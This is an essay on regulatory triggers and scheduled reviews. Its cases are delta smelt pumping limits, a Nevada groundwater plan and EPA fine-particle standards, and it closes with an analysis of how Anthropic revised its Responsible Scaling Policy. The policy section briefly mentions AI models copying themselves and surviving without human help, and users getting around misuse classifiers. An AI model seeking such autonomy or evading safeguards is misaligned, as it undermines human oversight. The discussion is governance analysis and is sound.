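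The judge soon ordered a temporary reduction in pumping, according to NRDC's *Federal Judge Orders Reduced Pumping to Protect Delta Smelt*, a statement by one of the groups that had sued. In December 2008 the Service replaced its opinion. *Decision on NEPA* (2009), a ruling in a later lawsuit, describes the new triggers. Under one of them, once the water reaches 12°C or crews find a female that has finished spawning, the flow towards the pumps in two delta channels must stay between 1,250 and 5,000 cubic feet per second until about the end of June. Managers can adjust the flow within that range as conditions change.

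### Nevada: a plan that did not say when

Las Vegas gets most of its water from the Colorado River. In 1989 its water district applied for rights to groundwater in valleys across eastern Nevada, planning to pipe it hundreds of miles to the city. The Southern Nevada Water Authority later took over the applications. By 2012 it had permission to pump about 84,000 acre-feet a year from four valleys. The Las Vegas Sun put the project's cost at $6.5 billion. Ranchers, Indian tribes and environmental groups objected.

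The State Engineer, the official who grants water rights in Nevada, gave the permission on the condition that the authority follow a plan for monitoring, management and mitigation. In December 2013 Judge Robert Estes sent the permits back, partly because the plan had no objective standard for when the authority had to act. It only listed things the authority could do if pumping caused harm, such as stopping the pumps, moving them or drilling new wells. The judge reasoned that if it was too early to set triggers, it was too early to grant water rights.

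That reasoning makes uncertainty count against whoever wants to go ahead. An applicant who argues that nobody yet knows enough to set a threshold is also conceding that the project can't yet be judged safe.

The authority returned in 2017 with a much more detailed plan, which the Nevada State Engineer's *Ruling #6446* describes. The plan defined five "unreasonable effects", such as conflict with an existing water right or the loss of a whole type of habitat from a valley's groundwater area. It also set two levels of trigger, both meant to go off before an effect became unreasonable. An investigation trigger required the authority to find out why a water level or spring flow had changed, and a mitigation trigger required it to put a remedy in place within 30 days. The triggers took account of seasonal patterns in decades of past measurements, so that an ordinary dry summer would not set them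 off.

Other provisions made the 30-day deadline more realistic. The authority had to buy equipment, sign contracts and obtain landowners' permission before any mitigation trigger was reached. The State Engineer would have the final say on mitigation. The ruling also required direct notice to the affected water-right holder.

Opponents wanted the triggers to depend on a computer model, which could have warned of damage before it appeared in a well. The State Engineer preferred measured water levels and flows because the best regional model could not reliably predict conditions at a particular place and time. Predictions could still prompt early action, but action became compulsory only when measurements reached a trigger. This is a reasonable compromise, though it ties compulsory action to measurements that may show damage later than a model could.

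Another weakness of the plan was that the 30-day deadline applied only if the authority's own pumping had caused the change. In a long drought, the authority and a rancher with a failing well could argue about the cause for much longer than 30 days.

The State Engineer found the new plan sound but denied the applications because Judge Estes had separately instructed the office on how to calculate the available water. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's top water regulator denies SNWA permits, appeals own decision*, the agency then took the unusual step of appealing parts of its own ruling. In March 2020 a district court ordered the State Engineer to deny every application in the four valleys. Neither the authority nor the State Engineer appealed, as Argent Communications Group (2020) reported, which ended the case after three decades. The authority kept water rights and applications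 in other valleys, so it had not necessarily abandoned the pipeline. But it never pumped water under the redesigned triggers, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

### What courts accept

Agencies lost more than half of the 31 federal decisions that Ruhl and Fischman (2010) examined in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*. The article concludes that even AM-lite, in which a plan merely promises to adjust, can hold up in court if agencies design it with more discipline. But an agency must still show that its plan will meet legal standards, however well it designs the adaptive procedure.

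The judge in the smelt case also ruled on salmon and steelhead trout in the same rivers. One measure in the plan for these fish required water of 56°F or colder in part of the river system. If the agencies missed that target, they had to look for other ways to comply and consult the wildlife regulator again before deciding the year's water deliveries. The judge accepted the plan's protective measures as specific and binding. Earthjustice's *Judge Tosses Biological Opinion for Salmon and Steelhead in California* reports that the judge still rejected the biological opinion as a whole, so a plan with a good trigger can fail because of other faults.

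In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a plan for about 2,000 gas wells in the Atlantic Rim area of Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management had promised to monitor the effects of drilling and adjust its protective measures. Conservationists argued that this was too indefinite. The outcome differed from the smelt case mainly because a different law applied. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to study likely harm and discuss ways of reducing it, but does not require the agency to prevent that harm. The Endangered Species Act requires a result, so an agency that relies on a trigger to achieve that result must show that reaching the trigger will lead to action. A court's approval may therefore be weak evidence that a trigger would protect anything.

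### How early a trigger must go off

Schultz and Nie point out that legal limits, such as a minimum viable population, make poor triggers because a response that begins at the limit comes too late. How far before the limit a trigger needs to go off depends on how fast the indicator is moving and how much lead time the response needs.

If an indicator rises at a steady rate, it will keep rising by that rate multiplied by the lead time after it reaches the trigger. Managers can avoid harm only if the total stays within the harmful level, so the latest safe trigger is:

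trigger = harmful level − (rate × lead time)

In an invented example, a rancher's well fails if the water table sinks to 60 metres below the ground, and pumping elsewhere lowers it by half a metre a month. The water agency needs three months to confirm a change, two to decide what to do and seven to connect the ranch to another supply. With this lead time of 12 months, the trigger must be at 60 − (0.5 × 12) = 54 metres. If the remedy is to stop the pumps, the lead time must also include any time the water table keeps falling after they stop, which can be long for groundwater. In a simulation that Judge Estes cited, the Las Vegas project had still not brought one valley's water into balance after 200 years.

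Many harmful things grow by multiplying, including invasive species and epidemics. Suppose that something doubles every D months. During the lead time it will double (lead time ÷ D) times, which multiplies it by 2 raised to that power. The trigger is the harmful level divided by the same number:

trigger = harmful level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ D)

Imagine a weed is spreading across the perch lake and doubles its area every four months. It will start killing fish when it covers 40 hectares, and the authority needs eight months to survey it, hire a contractor and clear it. Eight months is two doublings, so the authority has to act at a trigger of 40 ÷ 2² = 10 hectares, a quarter of the harmful level, when most people using the lake would see no problem.

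Small changes in the lead time move this trigger a long way:

| Lead time | Latest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 hectares |
| 8 months | 10 hectares |
| 12 months | 5 hectares |
| 16 months | 2.5 hectares |

The time between surveys also matters. If the authority surveys the lake only every four months, the weed could pass 10 hectares the day after a survey and cover nearly 20 by the next one. But if the authority signed contracts in advance, as the Nevada plan required, it could cut its lead time to four months and wait until the weed covered 20 hectares.

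People who expect steady change will set the trigger much too late. When the weed covers 10 hectares, it has spread by 5 hectares in the past four months, or 1.25 a month. An official who expects that rate to continue would use the steady-change formula and set the trigger at 40 − (1.25 × 8) = 30 hectares. But the weed would grow from 30 to 40 hectares in about seven weeks, and the contractor would arrive more than six months after that.

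Getting the doubling time wrong can also leave the authority too little time to act. If the weed actually doubles every three months, it will grow from 10 hectares to 40 in six months, two months before the authority can clear it. Managers who are unsure of the growth rate should use the fastest plausible one.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The formulas assume that managers know the indicator's true value, but a survey can overestimate it and set off a false alarm, or underestimate it and miss a real problem. Managers can miss fewer problems by lowering the trigger, but they will then have more false alarms.

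Suppose the lake authority's weed survey has a standard error of 2 hectares and its errors follow a bell curve. If the trigger is 10 hectares and the weed covers exactly 10, half of all surveys will show less than that, and the authority will wait when it should act. This table compares that trigger with a more cautious one. A false alarm here means a survey that triggers action on a 5-hectare patch that has stopped growing and needs none.

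| Trigger and survey | Chance of missing a 10-hectare weed | Chance of a false alarm at 5 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hectares, standard error 2 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 7 hectares, standard error 2 | 7% | 16% |
| 7 hectares, standard error 1 | 0.1% | 2% |

Better measurement reduces both kinds of error, so money spent on monitoring can spare the regulated parties some unnecessary restrictions. For a given survey, the right trigger depends on how bad each mistake is. If a mass death of fish is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary clearance, the authority should accept up to fifty unnecessary clearances to prevent one mass death. Reasonable people will disagree about these comparisons. According to Nie and Schultz, much of the controversy over triggers is about how cautious they should be.

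Very sensitive triggers cause a different problem, because people stop responding to them. The smelt matrix set its trigger for young fish at zero in May and June, the months when the pumps caught the most. State officials said they had never meant it to cause a meeting every time, only to raise awareness. Such a low threshold can serve as a warning but makes little sense as an order to shut down pumps. The Nevada plan addressed this by using a sensitive trigger for an investigation and a less sensitive one for compulsory action, so a false alarm usually leads to nothing more than an investigation.

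### Automatic or discretionary

Crossing the threshold of an automatic trigger obliges someone to take the stated action, while crossing that of a discretionary trigger obliges them only to consider it. The legal scholar Holly Doremus, quoted by Schultz and Nie, favours commitments made beforehand because they let people decide before a controversy becomes heated. They also give the regulated parties some certainty. An automatic trigger also spares an official from having to impose a visible burden today to prevent harm that may never come. At Glen Canyon Dam, where triggers are discretionary, officials repeatedly found respectable reasons to refuse to act.

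The case for discretion is that nobody writing a trigger can foresee everything. An indicator may move for a harmless reason, or the stated action may make things worse. Automatic triggers also make measurements more contentious, because who loses money depends on a single number. Parties may then press for a threshold so extreme that the measurements will never reach it, or tamper with the data, as the tuna boats did with their false logbooks.

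Discretion also takes time, so the trigger has to come earlier. If a committee needs four months to debate its response to the weed, the lead time rises from eight months to twelve and, by the growth formula, the trigger has to fall from 10 hectares to 5. Those who want more room for judgement should therefore accept an earlier trigger. In practice they often ask for a later one as well, which leaves too little time to use the judgement.

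Discretion carries little risk when harm is slow and reversible, but when harm is fast or permanent, the case is stronger for making action automatic while leaving some choice about its form. The later smelt rule did this by setting a range of flows, and the redesigned Nevada plan did it by letting the authority choose among remedies. The judge in the smelt case saw no conflict between enforceable measures and this kind of flexibility. Managers can also be allowed to depart from the rule, as in the tuna commission's clause for exceptional circumstances, provided that the required action goes ahead until someone justifies an exception.

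A trigger needs an indicator, a baseline, a threshold, a required action, a deadline and a named person who must act. Its designers should set the threshold by working backwards from the harmful level, assuming the fastest plausible growth and allowing for the full time needed to respond, including time for debate. If they can't yet say where the threshold belongs, they have no grounds for saying the activity is safe to begin.

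## United States air-quality standards: a five-year review clock

Besides triggers, legislators can set a date by which someone must reconsider a rule, whatever the measurements show. The EU's AI Act contains such dates, but the best-known example is from 1977, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review its national air-quality standards every five years.

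The standards limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, including ozone, lead and particulate matter. The EPA must set them at a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. That margin has to cover harms that research has not yet uncovered, as Walke (2025), an environmental lawyer, told a House committee. The right level may therefore change as researchers learn more.

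### A search for rules that plan for their own revision

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, treat these standards as the most fully developed case of what they call planned adaptation. A programme qualifies if it both commits in advance to re-evaluating a rule and works systematically to produce new knowledge for that purpose. They searched for such programmes across US regulation, mainly of health, safety and the environment.

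Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review existing rules, but only Bush's 90-day review of 1992 produced a public account of its results. McCray and colleagues found just eleven initiatives worth examining in a summary of that review, which covered nearly 40 agencies. Lawyers, officials and others suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide schemes brought the total to 32.

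The researchers then checked whether each initiative had happened and had changed the substance of any rules. More than half failed this test. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some of the remaining initiatives changed rules without gathering new evidence about their effects, while others gathered evidence but did not change the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

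Five programmes remained, covering air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and animals. The search was informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. Still, the result agrees with the surveys of adaptive management, which also found far more promises than working programmes.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. For instance, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice. Four of the five also involve the National Academies, a non-governmental scientific body that does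 not let a study's sponsor choose its panel or clear its report.

None of the agencies had enthusiastically sought planned adaptation, and where it existed, outsiders had usually imposed it. McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons. Changing a rule can look like weakness, and people may resent complying with a rule that could soon be relaxed. Some officials said they could not afford to re-examine old rules when they were short of money for new ones. Companies may prefer a poor rule to an unstable one, and campaign groups may fear that companies would outspend them every time a rule was reopened.

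A planned review gives people a reason to fund research, since few will pay to study a question the government has closed. But someone also has to fund the reviews. Scientists used to revise the human nutrition standards about every five years. After the National Institutes of Health stopped its core funding in 1995, each review had to wait for enough sponsors.

### Fine particles since 1997

An air-quality review starts with EPA scientists, who summarize the research on a pollutant's effects. A group of outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks the summary and advises on the standard. EPA policy staff set out the options, and the Administrator, who heads the agency, decides whether to change the standard. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the Administrator is barred from considering costs in this decision.

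The process has mattered most for particulate matter. McCray and colleagues cite calculations that particle controls accounted for about 90 per cent of the measured benefits of Clean Air Act rules, and that those rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation. These figures imply that particle controls produced about two-thirds of that total, although the estimates are very uncertain.

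At first the EPA regulated airborne particles of all sizes. Research then linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness, so in 1987 it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across. In 1997 it added a standard for those under 2.5 micrometres, known as PM2.5 or fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs. McCray and colleagues ask whether the EPA would have redefined the problem as readily without compulsory reviews. The limits for fine particles since then, in micrograms per cubic metre, are:

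| Decision | Annual limit | 24-hour limit | Years since previous decision | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | 65 | 10 | Lawsuit over a missed deadline |
| 2006 | 15 | 35 | 9 | Lawsuit over a missed deadline |
| 2012 | 12 | 35 | 6 | Court ruling against the 2006 annual limit, then a lawsuit over a missed deadline |
| 2020 | 12 | 35 | 8 | Scheduled review, three years late |
| 2024 | 9 | 35 | 3 | EPA's own decision to reconsider early |

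The 1997 limits rested largely on two studies. One followed about 8,000 adults in six cities for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other risks. The other found a similar pattern among about half a million people across the country. Industry groups doubted the results and wanted to see the data. The researchers gave their data to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, for an independent reanalysis. The reanalysis largely confirmed the findings in 2000.

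Congress meanwhile gave the EPA much more money for particle research than the agency had requested. With guidance from the National Academies, the EPA ran a ten-year research programme on the questions it would have to answer in the next reviews.

In 2006 the EPA tightened the 24-hour limit but kept the annual one at 15, although its advisory committee had recommended 13 to 14. An appeals court ruled in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained this choice, and the EPA lowered the annual limit to 12 in 2012. The Health Effects Institute later funded large studies of people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were breathing relatively clean air. In these studies, death rates still rose with pollution at concentrations below 12.

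The EPA nevertheless kept the limit at 12 in 2020, relying partly on a scientific assessment it had finished in 2019. After President Biden took office, the agency reconsidered the decision and in 2022 published a supplement to the assessment covering newer studies. It lowered the limit to 9 in 2024, as Vargas (2026) recounts in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*.

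### Deadlines that depend on lawsuits

From 1987 to 2020, the EPA took more than eight years on average to complete each scheduled review of the particle standards. The five-year deadline still mattered because health groups or states could sue when the agency missed it, and the case would end with a binding date.

This works only while somebody wants the review to happen. A law firm's survey in April 2026, Jenner & Block's *NAAQS*, found that reviews of the other five pollutants were all overdue:

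| Pollutant | Current standard set | Last review completed |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 |

Nobody was suing to force any of these reviews. According to Jenner & Block, environmental groups were choosing not to sue because they expected to dislike the Trump administration's decisions. The law requires the EPA to revise a standard only "as may be appropriate", so a review can end with no change or with a weaker limit.

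A bill in Congress would lengthen the cycle to ten years and let the Administrator consider, as a secondary factor, whether states could meet a proposed limit. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 27 to 23 in January 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action*. The bill's sponsor, Buddy Carter, argued that strict and outdated standards had held back states' economic growth. McCray and colleagues had also thought a cycle longer than five years might be adequate, given how slowly the science and the reviews move. But if the EPA missed a ten-year deadline by as much as it has missed the five-year one, reviews would come about thirteen years apart.

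### Who chooses the experts

By law, the Administrator appoints the advisory committee's seven members, who include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state air agencies. When reviewing the particle standards, the committee traditionally worked with a larger panel of specialists.

In October 2017 EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held agency grants from serving on the EPA's advisory committees, saying the grants created a conflict of interest. Critics replied that the policy excluded many leading university researchers but not people paid by industry. Courts rejected it in 2020.

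A year after Pruitt's order, the acting Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the specialist panel on particles and left the work to the main committee, having just appointed most of its seven members. The EPA said this would help it finish the review by the end of 2020. Congress had created the deadline to keep standards in line with the science, but the EPA was now using it to justify consulting fewer scientists. In April 2019 the committee asked for the panel back, or for a similar one, because it lacked some of the expertise it needed. Wheeler provided a group of consultants instead.

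Most of the committee's members then supported keeping the annual limit at 12. The dismissed specialists met on their own and recommended a limit between 8 and 10.

In 2021 Biden's Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee, saying that the agency needed to restore confidence in its scientific advice. The former chair, Tony Cox, joined a lawsuit arguing that the new committee was unlawfully unbalanced because it had no industry member. A judge refused to block the new committee. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that its members all agreed that a limit of 12 was inadequate. A majority favoured a limit of 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11.

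In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed this committee as well. It accused its predecessor of having politicized the agency's scientific advice. Critics said the administration was removing advisers whose conclusions it disliked.

New research may explain part of the difference between the two committees, but the choice of members probably mattered too. In 2019, the dismissed specialists recommended a lower limit when they had the same research as the committee that mostly wanted to keep 12. The specialists were not a neutral sample either, since the agency had also chosen them.

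Regulatory capture can happen through appointments even when the data are sound. A company that can't influence the air monitors or the health studies can still benefit if a sympathetic official chooses who interprets them. The dismissals do not prove that industry directed anyone, and administrations of both parties have removed committees. But each round of dismissals makes it easier for the losing side to reject the next committee's advice as political. The National Academies' panels are less exposed to this because sponsors do not choose the members.

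### The 2024 standard in court

Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the limit of 9 as soon as the EPA issued it. After the change of administration in 2025, the agency first said it would write a replacement, which would have required a published proposal and public comment. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the rule. The *DOJ Motion for Vacatur* argued that the EPA could not revise a standard without the "thorough review" that the Act requires every five years. The agency now considered the 2022 supplement too limited to qualify as one.

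The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously upheld the standard on 26 June 2026 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges held that only the five-yearly reviews have to be thorough. The EPA may revise a standard between them, using the most relevant evidence, if it explains its reasoning and meets the Act's other requirements. Vargas reports that the court thought requiring a full review every time would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science. Even so, the early revision took about three years.

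A new limit has little effect until the EPA identifies the areas that violate it. The agency missed its early 2026 deadline for doing so, and health and environmental groups sued. In July a federal court in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The EPA began the process in October but said it did not believe the standard should be implemented. Jones notes that a common type of monitor may read too high, so some counties may avoid being listed as violators by disputing the measurements.

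States then have to write plans for cleaning up the listed areas. The Act generally gives them until the end of the sixth calendar year after an area is listed to finish the cleanup, which would be 2033. By then, much of the research behind the limit will be more than ten years old. The limit remains in force for now but may not last that long, since business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*.

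### A separate legal track for rules that change

Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that American administrative law discourages agencies from revising any rule because it puts nearly all the effort before the decision. An agency has to predict a rule's effects in detail, take public comments and prepare for a lawsuit in which judges will examine its reasoning. Once the courts have approved the rule, the agency has little wish to start again, and Craig and Ruhl call reopening it "anathema to any sane agency".

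Craig and Ruhl propose a separate legal track for adaptive management and supply a draft law to create it. In the invented perch lake example, the authority would first have to show that its problem suited adaptive management. It would then publish a plan with goals, standards and monitoring, which the public could comment on and opponents could challenge in court. After that, the authority could adjust the catch limit under the plan without repeating the whole procedure each spring. At set points it would pause to evaluate the results and plan the next round. Craig and Ruhl accept that most government decisions do not belong on this track.

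*Craig and Ruhl's Model Adaptive Management Procedures Act* (Biber, 2019) replies that agencies generally want more freedom, whether or not they intend to learn anything. An agency could call a plan adaptive mainly to avoid lawsuits and public comment. Judges would struggle to detect this because they usually defer to agencies on technical questions, and here they would be deferring to an agency's decision to give itself more discretion. The draft's entry tests would exclude few programmes, since nearly every important one involves a complex system and some uncertainty.

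Biber thinks agencies usually act in good faith but can still make mistakes or come under political pressure. One political appointee badly compromised the US Fish and Wildlife Service's decisions on endangered species, and lawsuits helped limit the damage. Biber therefore wants closer review of each adaptive plan before an agency gains the extra freedom, but he concedes that too much review would defeat the purpose of the reform. In an earlier article, *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law* (Biber, 2013), he doubts that adaptive management can answer enough questions to justify rewriting environmental law around it.

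Existing law may be less of an obstacle than Craig and Ruhl suggest. Ruhl and Fischman wrote in 2010 that agencies were wrong to see lawsuits as a barrier to adaptive management, and the duck programme issued new regulations every year for three decades under ordinary procedures. It could do so partly because it chose from the same few sets of hunting-season rules each time, whereas an air-quality review reopens both the science and the limit.

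The dispute over fine particles supports Biber's worry about accountability. Ordinary procedure slowed the EPA when it wanted a stricter limit, but also kept the next administration from simply abandoning it. A faster process for lowering the limit from 12 to 9 could also have made it faster to raise it back to 12. Craig and Ruhl's plan might have prevented this if it had specified in advance what evidence would justify a change in either direction, but an agency that writes its own plan can leave that vague.

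A review deadline can keep a rule open to new evidence if the law also funds the research and lets outsiders enforce the deadline. The deadline guarantees only a decision, which may be to leave the rule unchanged. The official who makes that decision should not also be free to choose and dismiss the scientists who assess the evidence.

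## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: commitments revised by the company that made them

The head of the EPA can choose the scientists who assess the evidence on air pollution, but Congress writes the Clean Air Act and judges enforce it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, holds most of these roles under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote the policy, runs or commissions the tests, and decides what the results require. It can also change the policy. It published the first version in September 2023 and had changed it eight times by July 2026.

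The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. No AI company had published anything like it before. Eleven others have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on these frameworks.

### If-then commitments

In 2023 large language models were little more than chat programs, and the dangers that most worried Anthropic did not exist yet. The company therefore made if-then commitments. If a model gained a specified dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy).

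Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for more capable ones, in detail. ASL-3 resembled the complete trigger for the perch lake, with tests as the indicator, a described ability as the threshold and a set of safeguards as the required action. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, with most of the required action missing, because it could not easily specify safeguards for models several generations away.

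The policy also implied that if Anthropic could not get the safeguards ready before its models reached the next level, it would stop developing and deploying the models until the safeguards were ready. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

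When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had originally hoped that its staff would finish safeguards sooner if launches depended on them, and that rivals would publish similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. Anthropic recognized from the start that it might not manage the highest levels of safeguards alone, which could include protecting a model from misuse by hostile states. It hoped that governments would be helping by then.

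### What a year of practice changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of updates to the policy. In October 2024 it admitted there that it had fallen short of its own rules in four ways, and it published version 2.0 with new rules on each point:

| Shortfall in the first year | Approach in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Staff finished the latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, or less if effective compute grows fourfold |
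| Staff replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy named | No named tests; Anthropic must argue from the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Testers must match the effort a real attacker would make |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin | Informal estimates instead of a fixed margin |

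Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls created more than minimal risk.

Some of these changes reflected learning, mainly about testing. Teams with a deadline every three months had spent their time repeating tests instead of improving them. The removal of the safety margin is more troubling. Anthropic had found that nobody could reliably say how far a model was from a threshold. Managers on the perch lake who didn't know how fast the weed was growing would have needed to act earlier to be safe, but Anthropic dropped its numerical margin and asked its staff for a convincing argument instead.

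One change in version 2.0 did follow from a judgement about danger. The first policy had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for ASL-3. Anthropic had chosen this trigger so that some threshold would be in place while it worked out the real threats. It now concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify such strong safeguards, and it demoted the trigger to a checkpoint for more testing. A regulator practising adaptive management might have made the same change, but it would also have published the evidence.

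Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic much more room to loosen its restrictions in response to rivals. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote to the 2023 policy had allowed this in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would also have to press the US government to regulate. Testing its own models could not help Anthropic judge whether such a clause was wise.

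In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. It did so because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reason is sensible, but the old commitment would have mattered later, because it kept the company from reaching one threshold before defining the next.

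### The one time a new level took effect

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from that month, reported that evaluators had found the model might help novices make biological weapons. The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

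The best evidence that the policy worked is that Anthropic applied the safeguards without knowing for certain that its models had crossed the threshold, and found the cost reasonable. Anthropic also credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers than it otherwise would have, and some other companies then adopted similar ones.

The standard had become slightly easier to meet earlier the same month. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated company insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of novices using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by finding a general way around the safeguards than because one of a few employees stole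 it. This argument about risk is plausible, but Anthropic made the change just before the standard took effect, and no outside body had to agree that the standard was still strong enough.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, keeping its existing safeguards but withdrawing the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help an expert team create new biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends much stricter protections that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get past, whether to misuse the model or steal it. This would probably take security at about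 the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously committed to roughly that standard.

Two new kinds of document partly make up for the loss. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers its models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining danger, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals for its safety work, which it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments.

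Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. If a trial takes nine months and a company releases a new model every three, the results apply to a model that is three generations old. Fraser River managers also wait years for their results, but the salmon they count are much like their parents.

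Governments had also been slow to act. Anthropic had expected growing capabilities to prompt regulation, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little support in Washington. Anthropic might be unable to meet the policy's highest levels without government help. RAND describes its fifth security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

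Anthropic's argument that attracted the most attention was that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

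Whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe depends on how the others respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each create a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe, or about 6 per cent together. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4 per cent. The pause increases the total risk only if the other two then add more than 2 percentage points between them, perhaps because they take over the paused company's customers or lose access to its safety research. This could happen, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of it. The company also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

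Williams and Freund describe a further justification for the revision. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have committed the company to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Japan's tuna boats had a similar incentive to underreport their catch. The tuna commission kept the quota and found data that the boats did not control. Anthropic could likewise have asked an outside body to decide when a model had crossed a threshold, although it says that no well-established organizations exist for the related task of reviewing its Risk Reports.

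### Evidence, cost and competition

The ambiguity of the thresholds is the only reason for version 3.0 that came from monitoring Anthropic's own models. The company had learned that its tests could not establish how dangerous those models were. In the Nevada groundwater case, Judge Estes held that this kind of uncertainty counts against whoever wants to go ahead, and Anthropic had acted on much the same principle when it activated ASL-3. In 2026, however, it concluded from the same ambiguity that it should not bind itself to act alone, since unclear results would not persuade other companies or governments to act. Nothing in its explanation suggests that advanced models had turned out to be less dangerous than it had feared.

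The other reasons concern cost and competition. A regulator may properly consider both, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service did with closed duck seasons, but the Service presented doing so as a change to its objective. Version 3.0 also changes Anthropic's objective. The company used to promise an acceptable level of risk from its own models, and now judges its choices by the risk from the whole industry. It was open about this change, although nobody outside the company had to consent.

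For the most dangerous capabilities, the result is close to AM-lite. Anthropic promises more monitoring and disclosure than before, but in most circumstances no particular finding obliges it to stop.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations and makes a weaker promise for a third. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

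| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
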